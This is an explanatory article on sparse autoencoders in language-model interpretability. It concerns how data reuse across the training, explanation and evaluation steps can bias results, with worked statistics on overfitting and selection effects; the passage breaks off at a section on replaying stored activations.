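# Data splits and held-out evaluation in research on sparse autoencoders

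## What is a sparse autoencoder, and at which steps of a study is data used?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those signals into parts that a person can interpret. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers.

In an SAE study, both the language model and the SAE are trained on text. Researchers then search text for passages where each part of the SAE responds, describe the pattern they see, and check the description against more text. Often all of this text comes from one collection. Studies differ widely in how far they keep the data for these steps separate. A spam filter shouldn't be tested on the emails used to train it, but how much such overlap matters in SAE research is an open question.

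### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is called an activation, and the model that produces it is called the subject model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose a tiny subject model, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with a single layer. Each activation they studied held 512 numbers, one for each neuron.

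Reading such a vector one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the subject model is thought to represent. A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. If several thousand features each get a direction, the directions overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up traces of others. This does little harm as long as few features occur at once.

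Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can look polysemantic without any superposition, if the feature directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes. With or without superposition, single neurons are then the wrong unit to study, and it is more useful to look for a set of directions.

### The network itself

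An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $f(x)$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from it:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent, which fires on a token when it is above zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents fired. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

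Training adjusts the matrices and the biases $b$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latent values, which pushes the SAE to use few latents per token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The columns of $W_{dec}$ must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns. The loss uses no labels or human judgement. Researchers hope that latents that reconstruct activations sparsely will also be meaningful.

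The penalty has the side effect of shrinking all latent values towards zero, and later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK, which Gao and colleagues use, keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so one token can use more latents than another. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), sets every value below a threshold to zero and learns a separate threshold for each latent during training, as *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains.

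### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

Nearly every SAE paper reports some of these three numbers. L0 is the count of latents that fire, averaged over $N$ tokens:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\{\,j : f_j(x_i) > 0\,\}\big|$$

Explained variance compares the error of the SAE with the error of a lazy rival that always guesses the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

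Loss recovered looks at the subject model's predictions instead. In the definition of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, it is

$$LR = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{orig}$ is the model's ordinary next-token prediction loss (lower is better), $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation.

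As a toy example, suppose activations have two numbers and an SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same directions, every entry of $b_{enc}$ is −1, and $b_{dec}$ is zero. Four tokens have the activations (4, 0), (0, 4), (4, 4) and (0, 0). The encoder subtracts 1 from each number and sets negative results to zero, so the reconstructions are (3, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3) and (0, 0). The tokens use one, one, two and no latents, so the average, L0, is 1. The squared errors are 1, 1, 2 and 0, which total 4. The mean activation is (2, 2), and each token is at a squared distance of 8 from it, for a total of 32, so explained variance is 1 − 4/32 = 0.875. The first two latents each have a firing rate of 50 per cent, and the third is dead, meaning that it never fires.

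The drop from 4 to 3 is the shrinkage. With $\lambda = 2$, the loss on the first token is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, while a perfect reconstruction would give a loss of 0 + 2 × 4 = 8.

As an example of loss recovered, suppose the subject model has a loss of 3.0 on its own, 3.2 with the SAE in place and 8.0 with zeros in place of the SAE's output. The score is (3.2 − 8.0)/(3.0 − 8.0) = 0.96. If the baseline loss were 4.0 instead, the same SAE would score 0.80. Gao and colleagues object to the measure because of this dependence on the baseline. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss against the baseline of zeros, yet GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. A difference of half a percentage point in loss recovered between training text and new text could therefore reflect a considerable difference in how well the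 model predicts text.

All of these are averages over tokens, and the formulas leave open which tokens.

### The steps of a study and the data each one needs

Data is first used to train the subject model. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 100 billion tokens of The Pile, a large public corpus. Researchers who study a model someone else trained often cannot find out what text it was trained on. Text that was not used to train an SAE may well have been used to train the subject model.

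SAE training is the next step that uses a lot of data. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages of The Pile through their model and kept the activations of 250 tokens from each, which made 10 billion. They shuffled these and trained on a little over 8 billion of them, using each once, and they report that not repeating data was important for the best results. Other studies do repeat data. Gao and colleagues trained their baseline ReLU SAEs for eight passes. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made ten passes for the SAEs in their main comparison of interpretability. For another experiment they trained on the first 10,000 entries of The Pile, about 7 million activations. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes an SAE trained for 50 passes on a small set of activations from a drug-discovery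 model, with a 90/10 split of the data. An SAE has far more opportunity to memorise its training data in 50 passes over a small set than in one pass over 8 billion activations.

Training also uses data in less obvious ways, such as resetting dead latents. Bricken and colleagues measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, favoring inputs that the SAE rebuilt badly. They scaled each drawn input to length one and made it the latent's new direction. A reset latent therefore starts as a scaled copy of a single training example, though further training can change it.

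Researchers then choose the settings. For their ReLU baselines, Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates, five strengths of the sparsity penalty and two schedules for reviving dead latents, up to 40 combinations. Choosing among them requires comparing scores on some body of text, so that text influences the result. The choice also depends partly on judgment. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory equivalent of the test loss that guides ordinary machine learning, so they used a combination of reconstruction error, firing rates, toy models and inspection of the latents.

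Some designs need one more fit after training. A BatchTopK SAE selects which latents fire by comparing values across a whole batch, so a token's latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. To avoid this, researchers switch to one fixed threshold when they use the trained SAE (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* sets the threshold to the smallest positive latent value in a batch, averaged over a number of batches, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes it from statistics gathered during training. A single number estimated from many batches is unlikely to overfit much, but it affects every latent's firing rate.

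Once the SAE is trained, researchers collect the passages on which each latent fires most strongly. This takes a lot of text because some latents rarely fire. The latents of Bricken and colleagues typically fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. Karvonen and colleagues search 2 million tokens of The Pile at this step, and a latent at the rare end of that range would fire there about twice. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens of their training data for their displays of activating examples, enough for such a latent to fire about a hundred times. Reusing training data is tempting because researchers already have it and know that the rare latents fire on it.

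Next, a person or a language model reads the collected passages and writes an explanation, a short description of what makes the latent fire. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent fires in other passages, and the accuracy of its predictions is the automated interpretability score. Bricken and colleagues showed the explaining model 49 examples per latent and the scoring model a separate 60.

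Many studies then pick latents, for instance with a probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples), to make a claim about something specific. Cunningham and colleagues studied how a model completes sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. They ranked latents by how much each one mattered on 50 such prompts and used the ranking to choose which latents their claim was about.

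The last step is to test the claim by intervention, which means changing the chosen latents while the subject model runs and observing its output. Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on a variant of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied the chosen latents' values from that run into the original one, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the variant. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE is trained only on activations, not on their effects on the output, so those effects can serve as a check that is independent of the training. The check is not independent of a ranking of latents that researchers made by looking at the same effects on the same prompts.

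### Four meanings of "the same data"

Data reuse means using the same data at two steps of a study. The eight steps (pretraining, SAE training, settings and thresholds, collecting examples, explaining, scoring, picking latents, intervening) make 28 pairs, and a study can keep data strictly separate for one pair but not for another. For any pair, "the same data" can mean four things.

In the narrowest sense, "the same data" means the same tokens. A token here is one occurrence at one place in a text, so "the" in the opening line and "the" in the closing line are two tokens with different activations. An SAE scored on its training tokens is tested on the same activation vectors that were used to fit its weights.

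Two steps can also use different tokens from the same documents. For example, Bricken and colleagues did not use about 1.8 billion of their 10 billion activations to train the SAE. A test set made from these leftovers would not be independent of the training data, because training used an average of about 205 of the 250 tokens from each passage. The leftover tokens share a topic, an author and a vocabulary with their neighbours. A language model also computes each activation from the token and the text before it, so neighbouring activations depend partly on the same words.

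Using different documents from the same corpus separates the data a step further. Karvonen and colleagues train their SAEs on 500 million tokens of The Pile and also collect the examples for their explanations from The Pile. Whether the two sets of documents overlap depends on how the program reads the corpus, which papers seldom discuss in detail. Random draws from a very large corpus will seldom pick the same document twice, but two programs that both start at the top of the file will always pick up the same documents.

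In the widest sense, two samples are the same data if they come from the same distribution, meaning the same kind of text in the same proportions, even if they share no document and perhaps no corpus. Samples from one corpus can fail this test. If a corpus stores its news articles before its computer code, for example, its first and second halves are different kinds of data. Passage length also matters, because a token with a lot of text before it gets a different activation from the same token near the start of a passage. Karvonen and colleagues train on passages of 1,024 tokens but measure L0 and loss recovered on passages of 128.

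Strictly, held-out data are new tokens from new documents with the same distribution as the training data. Testing on another corpus changes both the documents and the distribution, so a lower score there could be due to memorisation or distribution shift, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### SAEBench

No single number is enough to judge whether an SAE is good, so Karvonen and colleagues assembled eight kinds of evaluation into SAEBench and ran it on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The results differ by measure. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine latents together, score slightly worse on reconstruction but much better on several other measures. Scores can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to data. In the announcement of the suite, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first reported that ReLU SAEs showed relatively little absorption, a fault in which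 one latent represents part of what another should represent. After the team improved its training method, ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption of all, and the team attributed the earlier result to a large number of dead latents.

| Measure | What it asks | Data in SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How many latents fire, and how well does the subject model still predict text with the SAE in place? | OpenWebText: 32,000 passages for L0, 3,200 for loss recovered |
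| Automated interpretability | Can a language model tell from the explanation which passages make a latent fire? | 2 million tokens of The Pile, 1,000 latents |
| Sparse probing | Can one latent, or a handful, sort texts by a given concept? | 35 tasks, each with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples |
| Absorption | Does a general latent ("starts with S") stay silent on words where a more specific latent has taken over? | The model's own vocabulary, split 80/20 |
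| Spurious correlation removal | Does switching off a few latents rid a classifier of a misleading cue, such as gender in guessing professions? | 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does switching off the latents for one class harm only the classifier for that class? | 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples |
| RAVEL | Can an edit move Paris to Japan and leave its language French? | 7,000 training and 3,000 test examples |
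| Unlearning | Can suppressing latents remove hazardous biology knowledge and spare the rest? | Latents chosen on biology text and WikiText, effects tested on exam questions |

Five of the eight measures come with a split into training and test examples. The split ensures that the small classifiers and masks that pick out latents are tested on examples they weren't fitted to, but the SAE itself may still have been trained on similar text. For unlearning, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues try 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, discard those that damage general knowledge, and report the lowest biology score among the rest. They use the same biology questions to select the combination and to score it, so the result includes some luck, and the amount depends on how noisy those questions are.

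## Why might reusing data bias the results, and why might it not?

Reusing data can inflate a score in two ways. The first is overfitting, where a model fits the random quirks of a sample and so scores better on that sample than on other data. The second is the selection effect, where a researcher who tries many candidates and keeps the best scorer tends to keep one that scored well partly by luck. This can happen without any fitting. For example, a researcher might train an SAE on one corpus, pick the latent that scores best on a separate set of prompts, and report its score on those prompts. The SAE cannot have overfitted to the prompts, but using separate prompts does not reduce the selection effect.

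### Overfitting

The size of overfitting is known exactly for least-squares regression, which fits a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) by minimizing squared errors. Suppose there are $n$ examples, the line has $p$ adjustable numbers, and each observed value is a true value plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. On average, as *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) shows, the squared errors on the fitting sample add up to $(n-p)\sigma^2$, and those on fresh observations add up to $(n+p)\sigma^2$. The fit absorbs $p\sigma^2$ of noise, which is therefore missing from the training error. The absorbed noise also pushes the line off course, which adds $p\sigma^2$ to the error on new values. Per example, the gap is

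$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} = \frac{2\sigma^2 p}{n}$$

With 1,000 examples, 100 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the training error is 0.9 and the test error is 1.1.

Statisticians call this gap optimism. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives the same formula, which holds when the new observations have the same inputs as the old ones. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) also states this assumption. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) derives that if the inputs are also new and are normally distributed, the gap becomes $\sigma^2\big(\frac{p}{n} + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\big)$. With 100 parameters, this gap is 0.21, compared with 0.20 under the simpler formula. With 900 parameters, it is about 10, compared with 1.8.

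All this is only a guide for SAEs, because they are nonlinear and their training stops short of an exact minimum. It's also unclear what counts as noise, since the same text always produces the same activation. "Noise" has to mean whatever in the sampled text doesn't recur in other text. Neighbouring tokens also share context, so a billion tokens carry less information than a billion independent examples.

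The largest SAE of Bricken and colleagues has 131,072 latents and about 134 million weights. It was trained on 8 billion activations of 512 numbers each, or about 4 trillion numbers in total. By the simple formula, the gap between training and held-out error would be less than 0.01 per cent of the noise variance. If overlap between neighbouring tokens reduced the effective amount of data a hundredfold, the gap would still be under 1 per cent.

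The gap can be larger for rare latents. A latent that fires on one token in a million fires about 8,000 times in 8 billion activations, but only about seven times in 7 million, the size of the training set in one experiment by Cunningham and colleagues. Each number in that latent's decoder direction is then estimated from about seven examples. With $p = 1$ and $n = 7$, the formula gives a gap of 29 per cent of the noise variance on the tokens where the latent fires. Those tokens are so few that the gap would barely affect explained variance.

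### The selection effect

Suppose $m$ latents have no relation to some label, and a researcher scores them all against it. Let each score be a z-value, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from zero, so that pure noise follows the standard normal distribution. The expected number of latents with a z-value above $t$ is $m$ times the probability that one of them exceeds $t$. The best score will be somewhere near the $t$ at which this expected number is one. For large $t$, the normal tail is approximately $e^{-t^2/2}/(t\sqrt{2\pi})$, which gives

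$$\frac{m\,e^{-t^2/2}}{t\sqrt{2\pi}} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{2\ln m - 2\ln(t\sqrt{2\pi})} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{2\ln m}$$

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, none of them related to law, and a researcher looks for the one most correlated with whether a prompt is about law. The researcher uses 1,000 prompts, half of them about law. A strong negative correlation would be as interesting as a positive one, so there are 32,768 chances of an extreme value. The rough formula $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ puts the largest z-value at 4.6, and the exact normal tail puts it at 4.0. On 1,000 prompts, a z-value of 4 is a correlation of about $4/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.13. For a single latent named in advance, a correlation of 0.06 would be significant at the 5 per cent level, and about 800 of the latents would pass that test by chance. On another 1,000 prompts, the chosen latent's correlation would be zero, give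 or take 0.03.

The number of latents matters much less than the number of prompts. With 16 million latents, as in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, the best z-value rises only to 5.4 and the best correlation to 0.17. With 16,384 latents but only 50 prompts, the best correlation is a little over 0.5.

Real latents are not independent, which reduces the effective number of tries and so the best score expected by chance. Rare labels can make that score much higher. If only 5 of the 1,000 prompts have the label, a latent that fires on a single prompt has a 1 in 200 chance of firing on one of those five, and if it does, its correlation with the label is 0.45. Among a thousand such latents, about five would reach that correlation by luck.

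Reusing data biases the results less when there is a real signal. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the choice of a winner among noisy candidates and computed ordinary 90 per cent confidence intervals for the winner's true value. Fewer than 1 per cent of the intervals contained that value with no signal, compared with 78 per cent with a medium signal and 89 per cent with a strong one. When one candidate is far better than the rest, it wins regardless of the noise. A latent with a true correlation of 0.8 would come first on almost any set of 1,000 prompts, and its score on those prompts would be close to 0.8.

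### Double dipping and sample splitting

Statisticians call using the same data to choose a question and to answer it double dipping. The term is also common in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked all 134 brain-scanning papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008. They found double dipping in 57, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. A brain scan measures activity in roughly 100,000 small volumes called voxels, and researchers often analyse only the ones that respond in an interesting way. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders do much the same when they pick a few latents out of thousands.

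The team demonstrated the bias using scans of volunteers who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to pick voxels that responded differently between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. It identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Replacing the brain data with random numbers gave equivalent results. Splitting the runs did not prevent the bias because the voxels had already been chosen using data that included the test runs.

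When the team chose the voxels on independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so double dipping had produced that finding. Accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75 per cent, which means double dipping had exaggerated a real effect.

Reusing data can bias a test even when the test doesn't repeat the selection criterion. In a simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a strict correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B inside it. The second comparison should have been significant by chance in 5% of runs, but it was significant in 20%. Voxels at the edge of the region had been included partly because their noise happened to be high under A. Still, the team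 did not conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong, since some distortions may be small and some claims may not depend on them.

The standard remedy is sample splitting, in which researchers choose a latent using one part of the data and test it on another. Because the parts are independent, the choice carries no information about the noise in the second part, so the latent's score there behaves as if the researchers had named it before seeing any data. This holds however they made the choice, so they can browse latents freely in the first part. The method doesn't assume a particular noise distribution, but it does need independent examples, and two passages from the same document are not independent.

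Holding out half of the 1,000 prompts weakens the search. A latent with a true correlation of 0.2 has an expected z-value of 6.3 on all 1,000 prompts, well above the highest noise score of about 4. On 500 prompts, its expected z-value is 4.5, and a useless latent would score higher fairly often.

### A precedent from single-cell biology

Biologists who study single cells have a problem very close to the one in SAE research. They count the RNA molecules from thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. The cells are unlabeled, so researchers use the counts to estimate a hidden property of each cell, such as its type, and then test which genes differ between the estimated types. They call the hidden property a latent variable, which is different from an SAE's latent. An SAE also finds structure without labels, and researchers then make claims about that structure.

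*Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Neufeld, Gao and colleagues, 2022) simulated 500 cells with five genes and drew every count from the same distribution, so there were no cell types to find. A standard clustering algorithm still divided the cells into two groups. All five genes then appeared to differ between the groups, because the algorithm makes the groups as different as it can.

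Splitting the cells doesn't fix this. A researcher can find the groups using half of the cells, but must then assign the other half to groups before testing them. The only basis for assigning those cells is their own gene counts. Cells with a high count for some gene go into the "high" group, so the test will show that this group has high counts.

An SAE computes its latents from the activation in the same way on held-out text as on training text. Testing whether a latent correlates with a particular neuron is therefore partly circular on any text if both values come from the same activation. Comparing the latent with something outside the activation, such as a person's label for the passage, avoids this circularity, and sample splitting then works. Most SAE tests that rely on labelled examples make this kind of comparison.

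For the cells, the team's solution was count splitting, which divides each count rather than the set of cells. Each counted molecule goes at random to a training set or a test set, so a count of 8 might become 5 and 3, and every cell is in both sets. Researchers group the cells by their training counts and test the genes on the test counts. The two parts are statistically independent if and only if the original counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare independent events. When the counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, the parts are correlated, and with enough extra variation count splitting does no better than double dipping.

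The team tried the method on 10,000 cells, many of them partway from stem cell to heart muscle. Count splitting and double dipping mostly picked out the same genes, because the signal was strong. On the 2,303 cells collected before development began, only double dipping gave false positives.

Count splitting doesn't apply directly to activations because they are not counts. In the 2026 review, Neufeld and colleagues describe a version for normally distributed numbers. If $Y$ has known variance $\sigma^2$ and $\zeta$ is random normal noise with variance $\sigma^2/4$, then $Y/2 + \zeta$ and $Y/2 - \zeta$ are independent. If the true variance is $v$ instead, the two parts have a covariance of $(v - \sigma^2)/4$, so one part again carries information about the other. Nobody knows the right distribution for activations. The subject model also returns the same vector every time for a given text,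 so there is no randomness to divide. The randomness comes from which texts were sampled, so it makes sense to split the texts.

Another option is to keep all the data together and correct the p-value for the selection. The corrected p-value compares the score only with the scores that chance would produce in datasets leading to the same choice. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that derives this correction from the code of the selection procedure. The correction is exact if the data are normally distributed with a known covariance, but yes-or-no labels are not normally distributed. The software also can't correct for a researcher's browsing, because browsing can't be written down as code.

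### SAE training sees no labels

Reusing data might not bias the results because the SAE's training loss uses only activations. An SAE trained without the label "law" cannot learn a chance association between that label and the prompts it applies to. A brain-imaging study, *Neural representations of situations and mental states*, defends its reuse of data on similar grounds. It selected voxels by how reliably they responded, then related them to ratings that were not used in the selection. The study concedes that the same selection would have biased an attempt to classify the situations themselves.

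A controlled benchmark of ordinary classifiers, not SAEs, gives some idea of how much labels matter. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured how much each of five kinds of leakage from the test set raised the test score of classifiers on tabular data. It compared each leaky run with a clean run on the same split, across eight datasets, three types of classifier and five random splits, for 600 comparisons in all. The score was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

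| What leaked | Average change in AUC, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Test labels, through a column that replaces each category with its average label | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Test labels, through the choice of which columns to keep | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copies of 20% of the test rows, with labels, added to the training set | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Test inputs, through the mean and variance used to rescale columns | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
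| Test inputs, through the medians used to fill in missing values | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

On average, leaks inflated the scores when they involved labels and had almost no effect otherwise, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Averaging labels by category added 9.8 points on one dataset and nothing on another where the classifiers were already near-perfect. Copied rows added 2.6 points for random forests, which can memorize individual examples, and 0.7 for logistic regression.

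The reassuring result for label-free leaks may not carry over to SAEs, because rescaling a column takes two fitted numbers and an SAE has millions. Sharma also warns against generalizing, and cites work by Moscovich and Rosset in which label-free processing biased test scores, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. The same could happen with an SAE that represents its training passages more faithfully than new ones. A classifier built on its latents might then do better on those passages than on new text, even though the SAE was trained without labels.

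In the benchmark, leakage was worst when each average was computed from few examples. In a separate test with logistic regression, leakage inflated results by 5.9 points with about two examples per category and by 0.6 points with fifty. By analogy, leakage would most likely bias results for an SAE's rare latents, which activate on few examples.

The argument from missing labels applies only to training an SAE and then testing its latents against labels, and even there it doesn't guarantee unbiased results. It doesn't apply to reconstruction scores, because the SAE was trained to reconstruct its inputs. It also stops applying once a researcher uses labels to choose a latent or to choose between SAEs. Choosing latents by label resembles the benchmark's choice of columns, which added about 2 points. That experiment added at most 300 noise columns to choose from, far fewer than the number of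 latents in a typical SAE, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### The corpus is huge and the SAE reads it once

When an SAE trains in a single pass, every batch of activations is new to it, so the loss measured just before it learns from a batch is a score on unseen data. If this running loss levels off and the text arrives in random order, there can be little difference between the loss on text the SAE has trained on and the loss on new text. Along with the tiny ratio of parameters to data in the example above, this is a strong argument that reusing training data biases average reconstruction scores very little.

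The argument doesn't apply to SAEs trained with many passes over a small dataset, such as the drug-discovery one, and it applies less strongly to rare latents than to common ones. The size of the training corpus also doesn't affect bias in the later steps of a study, which may use only 1,000 prompts, or 50. In the earlier example, the best useless latent reaches a correlation of 0.13 whether the SAE was trained on a million tokens or a trillion.

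### The aim may be to describe this very text

Reusing data doesn't bias a result that is meant to describe only that data. An investigator who asks which latents fired while a model wrote one particular answer already has all the relevant data, and using held-out text would change the question. The right measure of how well an SAE reconstructs the activations on a fixed collection of documents is its score on those documents, even if it was trained on them. The correlation of 0.13 is also accurate for the 1,000 prompts used to compute it.

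This argument holds at any step, as long as the claim is only about the data used. Claims about SAEs usually extend further. The explanation "fires on legal text" is also a prediction about contracts and court rulings that the model has not yet read, and a claim that a latent controls some behaviour is normally meant to hold for other prompts too. A researcher could limit the explanation to "fires on these 49 passages", but that would be of little use.

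## Does a sparse autoencoder reconstruct its training data better than new data?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) almost certainly reconstructs its training data better than new data, but for a large SAE trained on a lot of text, the average difference is probably too small to matter. The two main studies of how much data an SAE needs evaluate their SAEs only on text from outside the training set, so we have to infer the size of the gap from those scores, arithmetic, and a few small experiments in which overfitting became visible.

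### The running loss as a held-out score

In single-pass training, as the previous section noted, the loss on each batch just before the SAE learns from it is a score on unseen data. To put this exactly, let $x_t$ be the batch at step $t$ and $\theta_{t-1}$ the weights just before it, which depend only on earlier batches. If the batches are independent draws, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_{t-1}, x_t)\,\big|\,\theta_{t-1}\big] = R(\theta_{t-1})$$

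where $\ell$ is the loss on a batch and $R$ is the average loss over all text of that kind. The number in the training log is therefore an unbiased estimate of the held-out loss. One batch gives a noisy estimate, so it makes sense to average the last few hundred. An average over the whole run would be too pessimistic, because it includes the poor weights from the start of training.

This equality does not hold when training makes more than one pass over the data. From the second pass on, the weights have already adapted to $x_t$, so the logged loss is a training loss. A sudden drop in this loss at the start of the second pass would be a sign of memorization. A replay buffer, a stored set of activations that the program draws from many times, has the same effect, though the log may show no boundary between passes.

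Even in a true single pass, some of the data is not entirely new to the SAE. Training programs usually mix activations from many passages before forming batches, so neighbouring tokens from one passage end up in different batches. When the SAE reaches a token, it may already have trained on the words on either side. Web text also contains many copies of the same licences, press releases and cookie notices. Later copies count as new data in the training log, and they would also count as new in a held-out set drawn at random from the same corpus.

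Some activations repeat exactly even without copied documents. A given word at the start of a passage always produces the same vector, because there is no earlier text to change it. If a billion training tokens are split into passages of 128, there are 7.8 million passages, and a word that makes up 1 per cent of the text opens about 78,000 of them. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that an SAE's reconstruction error on such one-word inputs was lower for more common words. In the paper's words, the SAE "effectively memorizes the most common tokens". This memorization does not worsen a held-out score, because new passages open with the same common words.

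### Weights, tokens and rare latents

Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, has activations of 2,304 numbers at each layer. An SAE with 16,384 latents has $16{,}384 \times 2{,}304$ weights in its encoder and as many in its decoder, about 75 million in all. Training it on 500 million tokens gives more than six tokens per weight, but with only 5 million tokens there are about 15 weights per token, and memorization seems likely.

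The comparison is misleading, because each token gives the SAE 2,304 numbers to reconstruct. Five million tokens supply 11.5 billion numbers, or about 150 per weight, and 500 million tokens supply about 15,000 per weight. The regression formula from the previous section gives a gap of 1.3 per cent of the noise variance for 5 million tokens and 0.013 per cent for 500 million. If the SAE explains 70 per cent of the variance and the rest counts as noise, explained variance would be 0.004 higher on the training data than on new data with 5 million tokens, and 0.00004 higher with 500 million.

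The gap is again much larger for a latent that fires on one token in a million. Such a latent has 4,608 weights of its own, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. In 500 million tokens it fires about 500 times, and the formula gives a gap of 0.4 per cent of the noise variance for its decoder direction. In 5 million tokens it fires about five times, and the formula gives a gap of 40 per cent.

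The encoder can fail more severely, because it can learn to detect five tokens that have nothing in common. Suppose activations pointed in random directions. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, and the closest of 5 million tokens to a given direction has a similarity of only about 0.11. An encoder direction that sums the five activations has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, with each of them. With a threshold of 0.3, the latent fires on those five tokens, on no other training token, and practically never on new text. Real activations cluster by meaning, so a latent would usually fire on related tokens too, but a large training set does not by itself prevent a latent from detecting only a few unrelated tokens.

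Memorization by some latents would barely change the average score. If a tenth of the latents had each memorized five tokens, they would fire on about 8,200 of the 5 million training tokens, or 0.16 per cent. Even if they reconstructed those tokens perfectly, explained variance on the training data would rise from 0.7 by only 0.0005. A gap that small would cause little concern, even though one latent in ten would be useless on new text.

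This is most likely to happen in a wide SAE trained on a modest amount of text. The blog post *Domain specific SAEs* quotes an estimate from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens gets its own latent only in an SAE with about a billion live latents. By the same rule, latents for concepts that appear once in a million tokens would become common only in SAEs with around a million latents. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, an average latent fires about 24,000 times in 5 million tokens, which is plenty of examples. The largest SAEs usually train on far more text. The SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million latents and made a single pass over 136 billion tokens, in which a latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire 136,000 times.

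### Replaying a small set of activations

The best evidence on repeating training data comes from Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026). *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* studies how small a stored set of activations can be if the SAE trains on it repeatedly. The goal was to save disk space, since each activation of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, takes up 8 kilobytes, and 1.28 billion of them fill about 9.5 terabytes.

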